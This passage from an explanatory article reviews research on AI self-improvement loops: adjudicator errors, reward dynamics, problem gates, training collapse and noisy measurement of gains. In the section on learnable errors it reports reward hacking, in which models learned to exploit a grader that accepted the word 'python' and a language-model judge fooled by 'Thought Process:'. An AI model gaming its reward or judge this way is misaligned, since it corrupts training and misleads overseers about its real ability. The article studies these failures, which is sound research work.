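| 20% | 1,900 | 800 | 70% |
| 5% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 9% |

The adjudicator is equally reliable in every row, so the decline comes entirely from harder problems, which a proposer sets as the solver improves. To keep 90% of accepted answers right, the adjudicator could pass up to 16% of wrong answers when the solver is right 60% of the time, but only 0.6% when the solver is right 5% of the time.

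The damage is greater if later work builds on earlier answers. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten accepted answers all being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is about 51% at the accuracy in the top row and about 1 in 59,000 at the accuracy in the third row.

If the adjudicator's false-accept rate is zero, harder problems take more compute but don't add false answers to the training data. A solver that is right 5% of the time needs about 21 attempts per accepted answer, and one that is right 0.1% of the time needs about 1,050. Chen and Li's theorem about exponential growth relies on such an adjudicator, because each proved theorem becomes material for the next round.

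### Random errors and errors that a model can learn to cause

A solver can become more accurate even when two thirds of its training data is false. In the illustration, the adjudicator is always 9.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If the solver is right 5% of the time, 33% of its accepted answers will be right, and it will reach that accuracy if it learns to imitate them perfectly. Two more rounds on the same problems would take it to 83% and then 98%.

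Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same problem. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. On average, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the share of right answers that the adjudicator accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is negative, they take over. J is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 in the illustration, so the solver improves at every level of difficulty in the table.

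Adjudicator errors still slow learning more on hard problems. The formula predicts that learning will be 15% slower than with a perfect adjudicator when the solver is right 60% of the time, and 47% slower when it is right 5% of the time. If the solver is never right, p stays at 1 even with a perfect adjudicator. The loop can then make progress only if it finds easier problems that lead up to the hard one, as the conjecturer in Self-Guided Self-Play tries to do.

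Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by adding artificial errors to the rewards for programming tasks. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was less robust and collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

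All this assumes that the adjudicator's errors fall at random among the wrong answers. Suppose instead that the adjudicator in the illustration always accepts one particular trick and rejects every other wrong answer. If a tenth of the solver's wrong answers use the trick, the false-accept rate is still 10%. On problems that the solver gets right 5% of the time, the first round again raises its accuracy to 33%. But the other 67% of its answers now all use the trick, which the adjudicator accepts slightly more often than it accepts a right answer, so further rounds will slowly lower accuracy.

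Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the reward program wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct program. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In another study, a language-model judge was vulnerable to phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and after training 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:". The average false-accept rate is therefore a poor guide to safety. Developers also need to know whether the model can find the errors and trigger them repeatedly, as it does when it exploits the judge in a debate.

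### Filtering the problems and grounding the reward

Bad problems, like bad verdicts, can damage a loop. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated two safeguards. A data gate selects which of the proposer's problems the solver may train on, and a grounded reward compares the solver's answer with the true one.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in a loop like Absolute Zero, where the proposer writes a Python program and the solver predicts its output. The gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without a grounded reward, the solver's reward increased with the agreement among its 16 answers to a problem. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver failed, and the researchers judged failure either by the true output or by the output the proposer claimed.

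They also built a parallel task in a tiny language whose programs always return a single whole number, so no problem could have an ambiguous answer. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Solver's reward | Proposer's reward based on | Gate | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | True output | On | 67% | 63% |
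| Agreement | Claimed output | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| True output | Claimed output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Agreement | True output | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Agreement | Claimed output | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

The solver improved under every combination of rewards when the gate was on. With the gate off, every Python run collapsed, even those with grounded rewards, because the training set filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on display details. On the twin task, where every problem had one clear answer, solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy without clearly improving, and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed.

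Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues think this is because such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, which may be too general. Shafayat and colleagues rewarded agreement on mathematics problems that people had written, which were presumably as well posed as any the gate admits, and their model still collapsed. Voting may work unusually well for predicting a program's output. Pu and colleagues also trained for at most 700 steps with small batches, so a longer run might have collapsed too.

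They also tested a leaky gate with a solver rewarded for agreement. When the gate let through 5% of invalid problems, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test hardly changed. Python accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through 20% of invalid problems, but it was 0.4% when the gate let through 40%. Even at the 40% leak rate, an average over a wider range of tests remained slightly above its starting value, so developers who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

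Even with a strict gate and grounded rewards, the loop eventually stalled. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved slowly on stored problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. With the strict gate and rewards for agreement, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training set late in the run. The researchers attribute the stall to a shortage of new problems at a suitable difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

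### Rise and collapse under a code grader

A loop can also fail when the problems are fixed and a program checks the answers. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on competitive programming problems. A grader ran each solution and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

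Lin suggests that training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model's output until it lost much of its general ability to write code. That would be a failure of coverage in Schaul's sense, and it would have been hard to predict because the problems stayed varied. False accepts can't easily explain the decline, because a model that exploits a grader's mistakes gets a higher score from that grader, and here that score fell.

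The dramatic run used a single random seed. Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step campaigns, each starting from the model that the previous one produced. Over five seeds, the 7-billion-parameter model finished a campaign about 17 percentage points below its peak in that campaign, on average. No campaign lost more than 50 points. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not prevent the falls.

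| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Success rate after ten campaigns | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE, stopping early and keeping the best version | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO, stopping early and keeping the best version | 17.0% | 3 |

GRPO gave better results at the end of the chain, but the average drop within each campaign was nearly the same. Adding early stopping improved two of the three seeds further, while the third fell to zero in its last campaign. A correct adjudicator therefore doesn't make training stable, but it does let developers see the collapse and go back to an earlier version, whereas a loop rewarded for agreement would have shown a rising score.

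It is less clear how much lasting damage the training did. Lin reports that the success rate fell from 25.0% before training to 12.3% after five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, but a separate evaluation of the final models gives 41.5%, which suggests the model may have improved.

### Telling improvement from noise

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how such measurements go wrong in *Phantom Gains*. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers for three rounds and gave an untrained copy the same tests, so any change in the copy's results had to be noise.

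When researchers tested the same copy of the model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem, it appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. They had set it to always choose the most likely next word, but its answers still changed, mainly because the server processed many requests together. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Drawing 128 answers to each problem and comparing success rates removed nearly all the false changes.

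It is harder to tell whether a model can now solve problems it previously couldn't. Researchers often count a problem as newly solvable if the original model failed every attempt and the trained one succeeded at least once. But suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. It has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts, so about one in five such problems would look newly solvable without any training. By this measure, the untrained copy gained 7 of the 25 AIME competition problems it had previously failed.

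Xu and colleagues instead pooled eleven tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and tested each later change against this record. They found no false gains when they checked this method on the untrained model. They then compared ways of choosing which reasoning to train the model on.

| Source of the training examples | Change in accuracy on 60 AIME problems | Gains among 22 problems the model had almost never solved |
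|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers that matched the majority | +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points | 0 to 2 |
| The model's own answers that were correct | +1.8 points | 2 |
| A stronger model's correct answers | +13.0 to +15.8 points | 8 to 11 |

So even with a correct answer key, training a model on its own successes mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The experiment ran for only three rounds on one model, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that longer self-training would also fail. On the ten problems the original model had never solved, the difference between the stronger model's answers and the majority vote was too small to be conclusive.

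An average can also hide losses. On 1,163 problems of middling difficulty, training on correct answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems that it had solved before. Noise would account for about eight of these. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning on majority votes, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly in the AIME runs with all three seeds. In one of these runs, the accuracy of the votes on the training problems rose from 78% to 85% just as the model was breaking down.

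These controls would help with the theorem provers too. A prover that makes 1,600 attempts at each problem will solve some by luck, so comparing it with a frozen prover given the same number of attempts would show how much it had learned. Proofs found by luck are still valid, but the control helps test the claim that the next round will be easier.

### Rapid gains in one skill and general acceleration

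Many loops improve one skill quickly. In the 2026 experiments, Pu and colleagues' model went from 14% to 71% at predicting program outputs, and Lin's model went from 25% to 81% at programming before it collapsed. General acceleration would require each improvement to make later ones faster or less resource-intensive across many skills.

A steep rise on one test is weak evidence that a system's improvement is accelerating. In Jones's experiments with Hex, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. The program improved very quickly at first, even though each further 500 points took ten times as much compute as the last. To accelerate, a system would have to improve whatever produces its gains, such as the training algorithm, the choice of problems or the adjudicator.

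*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers on self-improvement. Nearly all study "bounded self-refinement", in which a fixed outside evaluator determines what counts as better. Very few study systems that also change the evaluator or the way they improve. Across these papers, improvement is strongest where checking is most reliable. Proof checkers are the most reliable kind of check, and a model's opinion of its own work is the least reliable. The sample favours recent papers and can't include work that AI companies keep private.

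*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer-reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion. Some systems keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next one. But existing studies have not shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

AI companies may be further along than published experiments suggest. Chen and colleagues mention Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, though they use it to frame their survey, not as evidence. That figure measures how much programming Anthropic has delegated, not how much faster its research goes. According to the same report, choosing which problems matter remained a bottleneck. None of the adjudicators in the six loops can judge whether a research question was worth asking, whereas a program can check whether code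 runs.
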